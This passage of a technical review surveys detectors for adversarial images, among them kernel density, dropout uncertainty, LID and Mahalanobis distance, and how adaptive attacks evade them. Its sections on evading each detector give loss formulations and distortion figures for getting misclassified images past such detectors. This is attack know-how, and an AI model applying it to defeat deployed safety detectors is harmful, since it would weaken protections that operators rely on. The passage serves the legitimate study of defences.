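The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two versions of deep kernel learning on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they could recognise SVHN images as unfamiliar. The two versions had ROC-AUCs of 49.8% and 87.6% with unconstrained networks, and both reached about 96% with constrained ones. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

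Preserving distances helps less with adversarial inputs because they are close to natural images. The lower limit keeps distant inputs apart but guarantees only a small separation for a small change. The upper limit may be more useful, since it forces an attacker to alter the image more to reach another class's activations.

Ordinary networks have no such limit, and attacks can move activations far. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the activations of adversarial and natural ImageNet photographs in the last convolutional layer. Many adversarial images lay far from their original class, and the great majority lay close to the target class. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that adversarial CIFAR-10 images usually had a higher density than their originals.

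An attacker can also directly make an input's activations resemble those of a natural image. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters a source image, within a limit on the change to each pixel, until its activations in a chosen hidden layer resemble those of a target image from another class. Images that Sabour and colleagues reconstructed from these activations looked like the target. Such an input can have activations that look entirely natural even when it lies off the data manifold in pixel space.

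### Vision-language models

More recent evidence favours the assumption that adversarial inputs lie outside the data distribution, at least for models that process images and text together. These models learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GeoDetect* that attacks push embeddings off the manifold of clean ones.

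They first show that the embeddings are anisotropic, meaning they vary much more in some directions than in others. One of their measures is the effective rank, which depends on the entropy of the normalised singular values and roughly counts the directions in which the data vary. Before any scaling, four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. The vision-language models consistently had a lower effective rank than a ResNet-50 trained as an ordinary classifier.

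They then compared the embeddings of clean and adversarial images in a version of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. The adversarial embeddings had more of their energy in directions where clean embeddings usually have little. They were also harder to reconstruct from the ten directions in which clean embeddings vary most, and they were distributed differently from clean embeddings along the leading directions.

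The theorem in the paper is meant to explain these results. It assumes that clean and adversarial embeddings both follow Gaussian distributions, that every clean embedding $z$ lies within $\alpha$ of the manifold, and that every adversarial embedding $z'$ lies at least $\gamma$ from it, with $\gamma > 3\alpha$. It concludes that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z' - z_u\| > \mathbb{E}\,\|z - z_u\|,$$

where $z_u$ is a random clean embedding. In other words, an adversarial embedding is on average further from clean embeddings than a clean one is.

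The theorem's assumptions already contain most of what a detector needs. If every adversarial embedding is more than three times as far from the manifold as any clean one can be, a detector that could measure this distance would never make a mistake. The theorem only translates that separation into distances between embeddings.

Even this step needs a further condition. Suppose the manifold is a horizontal line, clean embeddings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 along it, and practically all of them lie within 0.1 of it. A clean embedding at (20, 0) is on average about 20.2 from the others. An adversarial embedding at (19, 1) is 1 from the line, ten times the 0.1 limit, but its average distance to the clean embeddings is only about 19.3. The theorem would hold if no two clean embeddings were more than $2\alpha$ apart, but then the whole manifold would be tiny.

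Hasanebrahimi and colleagues justify the separation with a model of the attacker, who tries to make the distribution of adversarial embeddings as different as possible from the clean one. They derive the best adversarial embedding as

$$z'^{*} = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\lambda z,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the clean embeddings and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This formula shrinks every component of the embedding. With variances of 9 and 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the embedding (3, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.5). The share of its squared length in the low-variance direction rises from 10% to 74%, but the component itself halves. If the manifold is the high-variance axis, the attack has moved the embedding closer to it.

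The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They show that certain attacks on certain models produce inputs that differ geometrically from clean ones. But an attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to make the embedding look unusual, and the attack by Sabour and colleagues makes it look typical. One attack on a model called TCL was an exception in the paper's results, with adversarial images further from their nearest neighbours than clean images in only about a third of random pairs.

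### Unfamiliar inputs are not always attacks

Natural out-of-distribution inputs, such as photographs of house numbers given to a network trained on animals and vehicles, fit the assumption better than adversarial inputs do. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested many out-of-distribution detectors on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, 50 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 (a similar collection), and pure Gaussian noise.

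The table gives ROC-AUCs for four of the detectors. Dropout uncertainty here is the mutual information over 20 runs. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | 87.5% | 83.9% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 60.7% | 57.5% | 85.6% | 67.9% |
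| Distance to nearest neighbours | 85.0% | 84.9% | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| Ray's combined detector | 93.7% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 94.8% |

The combined detector uses Mahalanobis distance over two layers, similarity to the class averages and predictive entropy. A small network combines these measures. Its training examples included SVHN images and noise, so only the CIFAR-100 result tests it on a kind of image absent from its training data. The comparison between dropout and plain Mahalanobis distance is also uneven, because the dropout network classified 93.0% of CIFAR-10 correctly, while the network used for the Mahalanobis scores classified 87.1% correctly.

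Ray also found that pulling each class's activations into a tighter cluster lowered the combined detector's average to 93.7%, perhaps because this distorted the distances between classes. The difference is small, however, and the tighter version's average had a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points across five training runs.

A high score on this task doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch attacks. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in almost every respect, and nobody selected them to fool the network, whereas an attacker looks for an input that looks almost the same as a natural image but that the network gets wrong. A detector can therefore do well on average over unfamiliar images and still miss the few regions that an attack finds. In Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment, the same dropout measure detected FGSM inputs hardly better than chance.

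A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs may also flag harmless ones. A new camera, an unusual style of handwriting or a little sensor noise can move an image away from the training data without changing its label or causing the network to misclassify it. If attacks are rare, even a modest number of these inputs can cause most of the alarms.

Feinman and colleagues counted noisy images as negatives, which partly guards against mistaking harmless novelty for an attack. But pixel noise is only one kind of harmless novelty, and their results don't show how the detector would respond to other kinds. Some operators may want to reject all unfamiliar inputs because the classifier is less reliable on them. A detector that flags novelty is useful to these operators, but they can't take an alarm as evidence that someone is attacking the system.

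## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner built adaptive attacks against both of Feinman and colleagues' scores. Both attacks succeeded but needed more distortion than attacks on an undefended classifier.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants an input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$, that the classifier mislabels and that the detector accepts. In the slides for their paper, Carlini and Wagner combine these three conditions into one quantity to minimise:

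$$d(x,x') + L(x') + M(x').$$

Here $d$ is the distortion, $L$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label, and $M$ is small when the detector accepts the input. An attack on an undefended classifier minimises the same quantity without $M$. Attackers already do this by gradient descent, and they can use the same method with $M$ included if $M$ has a usable gradient.

The density score has one. With $s$ as the negative log density, its gradient with respect to the activations is

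$$\nabla_{\phi}\, s = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\phi(x') - \sum_i w_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are proportional to the kernel values of the training examples and add up to 1. Moving against this gradient takes the activations towards a weighted average of the nearest training examples of the predicted class.

Taking the logarithm keeps the gradient large enough for the attack to use. In the earlier worked example, with activations at (3,3) and a bandwidth of 1, each component of this gradient is about 5, while the gradient of the density itself has a magnitude of only about 0.000008. An attack that used the density directly would barely move, and the detector would look robust. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious choice of loss often makes a defence appear much stronger than it is.

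Dropout uncertainty is random, so a gradient computed from one run may not help with the next. But an attacker can replace $L$ with its average over many random networks, and this average has a gradient too.

Later evaluations also use attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) considers an attacker who raises the classification error while lowering the variance of the network's output. The adaptive attack in *USAD* maximises the classification loss minus the detector's test statistic.

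Any input that fools the classifier and evades the detector would also fool the undefended classifier, so adding the detector can never reduce the smallest distortion an attacker needs. The increase in distortion therefore measures how much protection the detector adds, as long as the attack comes close to the smallest distortion possible.

### Evading the density score

According to Pang and colleagues, the term that Carlini and Wagner added for the density score is $\max(s(x') - \eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is the median score of the training data. The term becomes zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. This target is stricter than the attacker needs, because a detector that flags only 1% of natural images must accept many inputs with below-median density. The measured distortion may therefore overstate how much an attacker must change an image to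 evade the detector.

On MNIST, the attack evaded the density score with a mean distortion of 3.81, up from 2.05 without a detector. A distortion of 3.81 is equivalent to flipping 14 or 15 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, or shifting every pixel by 0.14. A distortion of 2.05 is equivalent to flipping about 4 pixels, or shifting every pixel by 0.07.

The attack still worked when the attacker had only 5% of the training data. For MNIST's usual training set of 60,000 digits, that is 3,000 images, or about 300 per class. In Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge tests, when the detector is separate from the classifier, the attacker still has access to the classifier, so they can compute the activations of any image and lack only the detector's stored examples. A few hundred images of a class are apparently enough to find where its activations cluster, so keeping the training set secret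 gives little protection.

On CIFAR-10, most adversarial images had a higher density than the originals even when the attack didn't account for the detector, and Carlini and Wagner call the density score completely ineffective on that dataset. When Pang and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack on a ResNet-32 with standard training, nearly all the resulting images had a higher density than the median training image.

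### Evading dropout uncertainty

Dropout uncertainty still detected 60% of the adversarial inputs from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. For their second attack, they changed the loss. They sampled several networks with different units switched off, kept those networks fixed, and searched for an image that all of them would assign to the target class. If nearly every random network confidently gives the same wrong answer, the variance between runs is close to zero, so the attack does not have to minimise it directly.

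The second attack succeeded 98% of the time. The table compares its distortion with the results for the density score and for three detectors that rely on further training.

| Detector | Data set | Mean distortion, no detector | Mean distortion, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 1.1 |
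| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

Carlini and Wagner describe the increase in distortion for dropout on CIFAR-10 as a factor of about five. The factor is 6.5 relative to the 0.169 they report for their undefended ResNet, so the dropout network may have had a higher baseline than that ResNet. They also call 3.68 the largest distortion that any of the ten detectors required, but the density score required 3.81 on MNIST, and elsewhere they correctly name density as the most effective defence on that data set. The case for dropout as the stronger of the two scores therefore rests on CIFAR-10.

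The protection these increases offer depends on whether a person would notice the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a distortion of 1.1 equals shifting each value by about 2% of its range. Carlini and Wagner judge such changes entirely imperceptible. On MNIST, they consider a distortion of 3.68 almost perceptible.

In an MNIST experiment in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017), an iterative attack on dropout networks gradually turned digits into other digits. By the time the network was confident that an image showed the target, a zero, the image looked much like one. This suggests that an attacker who pushes a dropout network harder may produce images that are no longer adversarial in the usual sense, because people also read them as the target digit. However, the experiment did not include an attack designed to evade a detector,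 and handwritten digits are unusually simple images.

### Why randomness raises the cost

An attack on one fixed network can stop once a wrong class has the largest logit, but an attack that also has to evade the dropout detector must give that same class the largest logit in almost every random network the detector might draw.

Carlini and Wagner use 30 runs and a threshold so low that a single run switching completely back to the original class flags the input. If each random network returns to the original class with probability $q$, independently of the others, the input passes only if none of the 30 runs does this, which has probability $(1-q)^{30}$. To pass 98% of the time, $q$ must be below 0.07%, so more than 99.9% of the random networks have to give the wrong label.

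To evade the dropout uncertainty detector, an attacker needs the wrong class to have a substantial lead over the correct one. If the lead varies between dropout runs according to a normal distribution, its average has to be at least 3.2 standard deviations above zero, whereas an attack on a fixed network only needs a lead just above zero. Even 3.2 standard deviations may not be enough, because runs in which the wrong class wins narrowly also add variance.

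The attacker cannot know which units the detector will switch off next. They build the image using a sample of dropout networks, and it then has to fool new networks drawn from the same distribution. This resembles transfer, because in both cases the image cannot depend on the details of a single network. But dropout networks share their trained weights, so they are probably more alike than networks trained separately.

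Carlini and Wagner attribute the large increase in distortion on CIFAR-10 to dropout, which forces the adaptive attacker to make inputs that are nearly transferable. On that dataset, transferable adversarial inputs need about four times as much distortion as ones that only have to fool a known network, and nearly transferable inputs need most of that extra distortion.

### When the attacker lacks the model

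For the limited-knowledge test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different subsets of the data, attacked one with full knowledge of it, and tried the resulting images on the other. The images fooled the second network and evaded its dropout detector 90% of the time. Raising the mean distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased the success rate to 98%.

They consider the small gap between 3.68 and 4.23 a success for the defence, because the adaptive attacker has to work almost as hard as one without access to the model. But this is also the most that randomness can achieve in this way. If an attacker can make transferable inputs at an acceptable distortion, hiding the dropout choices won't stop the attack.

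Dropout does not appear to make adversarial inputs harder to transfer on MNIST. Between two undefended networks, each trained on half of the data, adversarial inputs transferred 98% of the time at a mean distortion of 5.1, which is more than the 4.23 needed with dropout. A plausible reason is that the attack on dropout optimised the image against many networks at once, while the attack on the undefended model used only one. The models may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

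Carlini and Wagner conclude that dropout was the only defence they tested that was "not completely broken". They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work, particularly if someone could find a way to eliminate transfer. Their conclusion is fair as a ranking of the ten detectors, but attackers who knew about dropout still succeeded 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 with invisible changes, so it fails as a defence for any system that has to withstand informed attackers.

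### Nobody seems to have attacked the combined detector

Carlini and Wagner attacked the two scores separately, but Feinman and colleagues recommended combining them in a logistic regression. There appears to be no published adaptive attack on the combined detector.

Later work sometimes blurs this distinction. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) states that detection based on kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty was the most robust of ten approaches against white-box attacks. This claim seems to refer to Carlini and Wagner's evaluation, which supports a claim about each score but not about their combination. Braunegg and colleagues, who adapted both scores to printed patches, are more careful and describe only dropout uncertainty as harder to evade.

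The closest available test replaces dropout with other detectors. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined the density score with two trained detectors on CIFAR-10: a second network that reads the image, and Metzen and colleagues' network, which reads hidden layers. The combined system flagged an input if any detector did. He and colleagues treated "flagged" as an eleventh class and attacked the whole system at once, using images from a random sample of 100. The mean distortion rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still imperceptible.

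They also made adversarial inputs against each detector alone and measured how often these inputs fooled the others.

| Inputs made to evade | Fooled network on image | Fooled network on hidden layers | Fooled density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Network on hidden layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density score | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that combining the detectors added little because inputs that fool one often fool the others. Their explanation is convincing for the density score, which accepted more than 90% of the inputs made to evade either of the other detectors. It is less convincing in the opposite direction, since inputs made to evade density fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time. The density score rejected few adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well density and dropout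 would work together on a data set where both are useful.

He et al. also tested feature squeezing, which combines two methods meant to complement each other. It compares the network's output on an image with its output on simplified versions of that image. One version has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels, and another is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few. The combination did not stop the attack on MNIST, but it raised the mean distortion needed to 4.76, 23% more than the 3.86 needed to fool the network after colour reduction alone.

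### Do the two conditions conflict?

If the changes that raise density also raised dropout uncertainty, an attacker might find it very hard to get high density and low uncertainty together. An input can look normal on one score and suspicious on the other, as with BIM-B on CIFAR-10, where the dropout runs usually agreed but density fell.

An image that evades the density score can still have high dropout uncertainty. Feinman and colleagues' networks use dropout before the last hidden layer as well as after it. Two images can therefore have the same activations in that layer when all units are on, and so the same density, but their outputs can vary by different amounts when dropout switches off earlier units.

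Still, an altered image could in principle meet both conditions. Feinman and colleagues apply dropout only after the last pooling layer, where the convolutional part of the network ends. Both scores and the predicted label depend on the image only through the activations at that point. If an altered image of a cat had the same activations there as a natural photograph of a dog, it would get the label "dog", the same density score and the same distribution of dropout outputs, so no combination of the scores could flag it more often than the natural photograph.

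The attack by Sabour and colleagues makes the hidden activations of one image resemble those of another, which suggests that attackers can match natural activations closely. They don't need an exact match, because a detector with few false alarms has to accept a range of natural activations. It isn't known how much they would have to distort an image to get close enough.

If a detector flags any input that either score would flag, evading it takes at least as much distortion as evading the harder score alone. In the separate tests, that was about 3.8 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. This rough lower limit assumes that the networks and thresholds stay the same and that the separate attacks found nearly the smallest possible distortions.

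Even this limit does not strictly apply to Feinman and colleagues' logistic regression, because it adds the scores, so a low score on one can offset a high score on the other. With the weights in the earlier example, the regression gives a probability above 50% when the two standardised scores add up to more than 2. An input with an uncertainty score of −0.5 could have a density score as high as 2.5 without being flagged. A detector with a separate limit of 2 on each score would catch any such input with a density score above 2.

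*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) tested adaptive attacks on its own detector, including one similar to Carlini and Wagner's attack on the density score, and detection fell from almost 100% to 85% at worst. The paper also argues for combining detectors, because fooling two of its detectors at once while reaching a chosen label would be a harder optimisation problem, but it did not test this.

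The problem would indeed be at least as hard, but a failed attack is weak evidence that it is hard enough to stop an attacker. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) found that attacks that must meet several conditions often over-optimise one at the expense of another. It proposes a method that keeps progress against the classifier from undoing progress against the detector. A standard attack on the combined density and dropout detector could fail for the same reason, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout did.

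Some evidence suggests that an attacker may not need to optimise against the combined detector. *MEAD* (2022) attacked CIFAR-10 images with four loss functions, none aimed at the detector, and counted the detector as successful only if it caught every version that fooled the classifier. For PGD attacks with a limit on the sum of the pixel changes, the combined detector's ROC-AUC was between 37% and 41%. It was between 54% and 73% against one loss function at a time.

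*MEAD* describes the combined detector as worse than random in most settings. That is too harsh for the figures below 50%, because the detector had to catch all four altered versions of an image, which is harder than catching one. If scores were random and independent, all four would outrank a natural image only 20% of the time. But at 95% detection, the detector wrongly rejected about 97% of natural images. An attacker who could try several standard attacks and see which one got through would have had little difficulty evading it.

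## Do better density estimates hold up against an attacker who knows them?

Since 2017, researchers have replaced the kernel density estimate with other measures of how an input's activations relate to the training data. They have also trained networks to produce activations that make density a better detector. Most of these methods detect adversarial inputs better than the original detector does when the attacker is unaware of the detector. They have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them, though retraining the network has forced those attackers to distort images more.

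### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly an input gains neighbours as the distance from it increases. In a flat region with $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$. If doubling the radius around an input raises the number of neighbours from 10 to 40, the data are locally two-dimensional.

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random example lies within distance $r$ of the input. The LID is

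$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

which equals $m$ when $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

An input with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an estimated LID of 1.7, while one with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 has an estimated LID of 12.5. Multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the estimate, so LID needs no bandwidth. It does need a value for $k$, but Ma and colleagues found that their results varied less with $k$ than the density detector's did with the bandwidth. In their example, a normal point and an adversarial point both had a kernel density of 0.92, but the normal point's LID was 1.53 and the adversarial point's was 4.36.

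Ma and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to have a higher LID because an attack can change every pixel, which moves the input in directions where natural images hardly vary. The neighbours of such an input also tend to come from more than one part of the data manifold, so they spread out in more directions.

Their detector estimates the LID in every layer of the network, using a random batch of 100 training images, and combines the estimates in a logistic regression. The neighbours can belong to any class, whereas the original density score uses only examples of the predicted class. The table compares the ROC-AUC of LID with that of density and dropout uncertainty combined. As in Feinman and colleagues' experiment, the negatives include noisy images.

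| Attack | MNIST, density + dropout | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, density + dropout | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, density + dropout | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.4% | 96.9% | 70.4% | 82.4% | 86.9% | 97.6% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 83.6% | 87.6% |
| BIM-B | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| JSMA | 90.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| C&W | 95.4% | 99.2% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 90.7% | 97.6% |

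LID did better in all 15 comparisons. Ma and colleagues describe the margins as large, but six of them were below two percentage points. The biggest gains were against FGSM. It is unclear whether the density score used every layer, so some of the improvement may come from the additional layers rather than the new estimator.

On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues also trained the regression on FGSM inputs alone and tested it on the other attacks. ROC-AUC ranged from 82% to 93% for LID and from 69% to 91% for density. For dropout uncertainty, it fell to 2.65% on BIM-B, which lowers uncertainty, whereas FGSM tends to raise it.

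A later test was less favourable to LID. Lee and colleagues fitted a LID detector to FGSM inputs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, and its ROC-AUC on BIM inputs was only 55.8%. It reached 96.9% when they fitted it to BIM inputs instead.

### Attacks on LID

Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by minimising

$$\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\big(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big),$$

where the two $\ell$ terms penalise an input that the classifier labels correctly or that has a high LID. They searched for the best $\alpha$ for each of 1,000 images per data set. Against a detector that used only the layer before the softmax, the attack failed for 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. Against the detector that used every layer, it always failed.

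These failure rates are implausibly high. The attack had no limit on distortion, so in principle it could have turned each image into a natural image of another class, which the detector would usually accept. It probably failed because its search was poor. The gradient of the LID estimate jumps whenever the set of nearest neighbours changes, which makes it a poor guide for the search. The test against every layer was also weak because the attack was designed to lower the LID in only one of them.

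In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list such a failure at unlimited distortion as a sign that a defence merely hides useful gradients from the attack. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven, including LID, relied on this effect.

Athalye and colleagues defeated LID without an adaptive attack. The detector missed high-confidence C&W inputs made by an attacker who did not know about it. They reported that the defended system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5% when each pixel could change by at most 0.031. They acknowledge that Ma and colleagues had not intended the detector as a defence. Ma and colleagues had also said their result held for the ordinary, low-confidence version of C&W, and left other confidence levels to future work.

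In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also found that LID detects attacks less well as the attacks' confidence rises, and that it is ineffective against adversarial inputs transferred from another network.

A plausible explanation is that a high-confidence input lies deeper inside the wrong class's region, so more of its neighbours come from that class and the LID falls. But confidence cannot be the only factor, because BIM-B inputs are also high-confidence and LID detected nearly all of them. BIM-B can overshoot the training examples, whereas C&W only needs to reach the confidence margin the attacker chose.

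*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* also reports mixed results. LID was much better than density and dropout combined on most attacks, but it raised many false alarms when trained on PGD or C&W inputs, except on MNIST. It also did poorly on Tiny ImageNet. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs, evaded LID on most data sets by producing inputs at the decision boundary. LID therefore has difficulty with some inputs close to the boundary as well as some far beyond it.

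An attacker can also avoid LID's unreliable gradient. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) describes an attack that moves the adversarial input's activations towards those of a natural image with a different label. This attack evaded LID up to 72% of the time. It follows the same logic as the attack by Sabour and colleagues, since an input whose activations match those of a natural image will also have similar distances to its neighbours.

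The same attack evaded the paper's own detector only 16% of the time. The paper attributes this to the detector's lack of a usable gradient, and considers gradients the fundamental weakness of the other methods. But the lack of a usable gradient is a poor reason for confidence, because Athalye and colleagues attacked several such defences by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The 16% figure comes from a single attack that did not use such an approximation.

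### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues replace the kernels around individual training examples with one Gaussian distribution per class. They compute the average activations $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which all classes share:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class,

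$$M(x) = \min_c\,\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

and a higher score means a more suspicious input. (Lee and colleagues use the negative of this quantity as a confidence score.)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activations normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 9 and 1, and the class average is (0,0). Inputs at (3,0) and (0,3) are equally far from the average in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 9, so the second input looks much more unusual. A Gaussian kernel centred on the class average, with one bandwidth for all directions, would treat the two the same.

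The method also needs far less storage. For ten classes and a layer of 128 units, it keeps 17,664 numbers, compared with 6.4 million for kernel density on CIFAR-10. But a single Gaussian cannot represent a class whose examples form several separate groups.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians with a link to the softmax classifier. If each class follows a Gaussian with the same covariance and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives class $c$ a log-probability of

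$$\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

plus a term that is the same for every class. This is linear in the activations, just like a logit. But the argument works in only one direction. Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, while a network with a softmax output can have activations of any shape. The better evidence is empirical: assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax.

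Before scoring an input, Lee and colleagues also shift each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, because this tends to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. They compute a score in several layers and add the scores, with weights from a logistic regression. To keep the early layers' activations to a manageable size, they average each channel over the image.

The table gives ROC-AUCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. "Density + softmax" is a variant of the 2017 detector without dropout. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary. In the last column, the regression was trained only on FGSM inputs.

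| Attack | Density + softmax | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 82.3% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| C&W | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

Mahalanobis distance did best on all four attacks here and in most of the other comparisons, though LID detected DeepFool slightly better on a second network. When the regressions were trained only on FGSM inputs, Mahalanobis distance beat LID on the other three attacks for every network and data set. However, its ROC-AUC on DeepFool here fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

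LID's ROC-AUC on C&W inputs was 82.2%, but Ma and colleagues reported 98.9% on the same data set with a simpler network. This difference is larger than the gap between LID and Mahalanobis distance in the table, so the network and the details of the attack can matter as much as the choice of estimator.

The classes may also matter less to the method than its derivation implies. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) repeated the comparison with a version that ignores class labels, and that version scored close to the original. If the classes do matter less, much of the detection comes from activations that are unusual for any class, and less from a mismatch between the input and its predicted label.

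### Attacks on Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance is convenient for an adaptive attacker to optimize. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the activations is $2\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$, which is smooth as long as the closest class stays the same and is zero only at the class mean. The attacker therefore avoids two difficulties: the neighbours used by LID can change during the attack, and the gradient of the raw kernel density vanishes far from the data.

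The attack in *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* evaded MDA, apparently the Mahalanobis detector, up to 80% of the time. LID did slightly better, at 72%, but both rates are far too high for either detector to be useful against an informed attacker.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports an even clearer failure with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The detector flagged every input from an attacker who was unaware of it. When the attacker added a small penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, the detector flagged none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The inputs also evaded a second detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker only needed to know which kind of detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density similarly needed only a small share of the training data.

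However, these inputs differed from the originals by about 12 in $L_2$ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 22% of its range, so these are not adversarial inputs in the usual sense. The experiment shows that an attacker can easily lower the distance, but not how much distortion this requires when the change has to stay small.

### Training the network to make density work

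Pang and colleagues kept the kernel density score but changed the network. The ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, depends only on the probability of the true class $y$. If a three-class network gives the true class 98%, the loss is the same whether the other two classes get 2% and 0% or 1% each. The activations for inputs of one class can therefore spread out in directions that affect only how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

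Reverse cross-entropy removes this freedom. For $L$ classes, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\ln p_j,$$

which is lowest when the true class has a probability of zero and all the wrong classes have equal probabilities. The network learns to be as wrong as possible in an orderly way. After training, Pang and colleagues change the sign of every logit, which makes the true class the most likely one.

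For example, suppose the trained network outputs logits of −5, 0 and 0 for an image, with the true class first. The softmax probabilities are 0.3%, 49.8% and 49.8%. Reversing the signs gives logits of 5, 0 and 0, and probabilities of 98.7%, 0.7% and 0.7%.

Because the wrong classes have nearly equal logits, the activations of each class cluster near a lower-dimensional region. A narrower kernel then fits well, and Pang and colleagues reduced the bandwidth from 1.96 to 0.62. To get a normal density score, an attacker has to move an input's activations into this smaller region.

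Pang and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. If an attacker could move an input only through the region where all the wrong classes are equally likely, the input would reach the decision boundary at a point where every class has the same probability, which is 10% for ten classes. A detector could easily catch such low confidence. But a detector checks only the final input, not the path to it, so the attacker can jump directly into the corresponding region of another class. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out confident adversarial inputs with normal densities.

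Training with reverse cross-entropy had almost no effect on accuracy, as a ResNet-32 misclassified 7.02% of CIFAR-10 test images after it and 7.13% after ordinary training. The table shows the density score's ROC-AUC against unaware attackers for both networks. The high-confidence attack is C&W with a required lead of 10 between the logits. ILCM is a version of BIM that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

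| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, reverse | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
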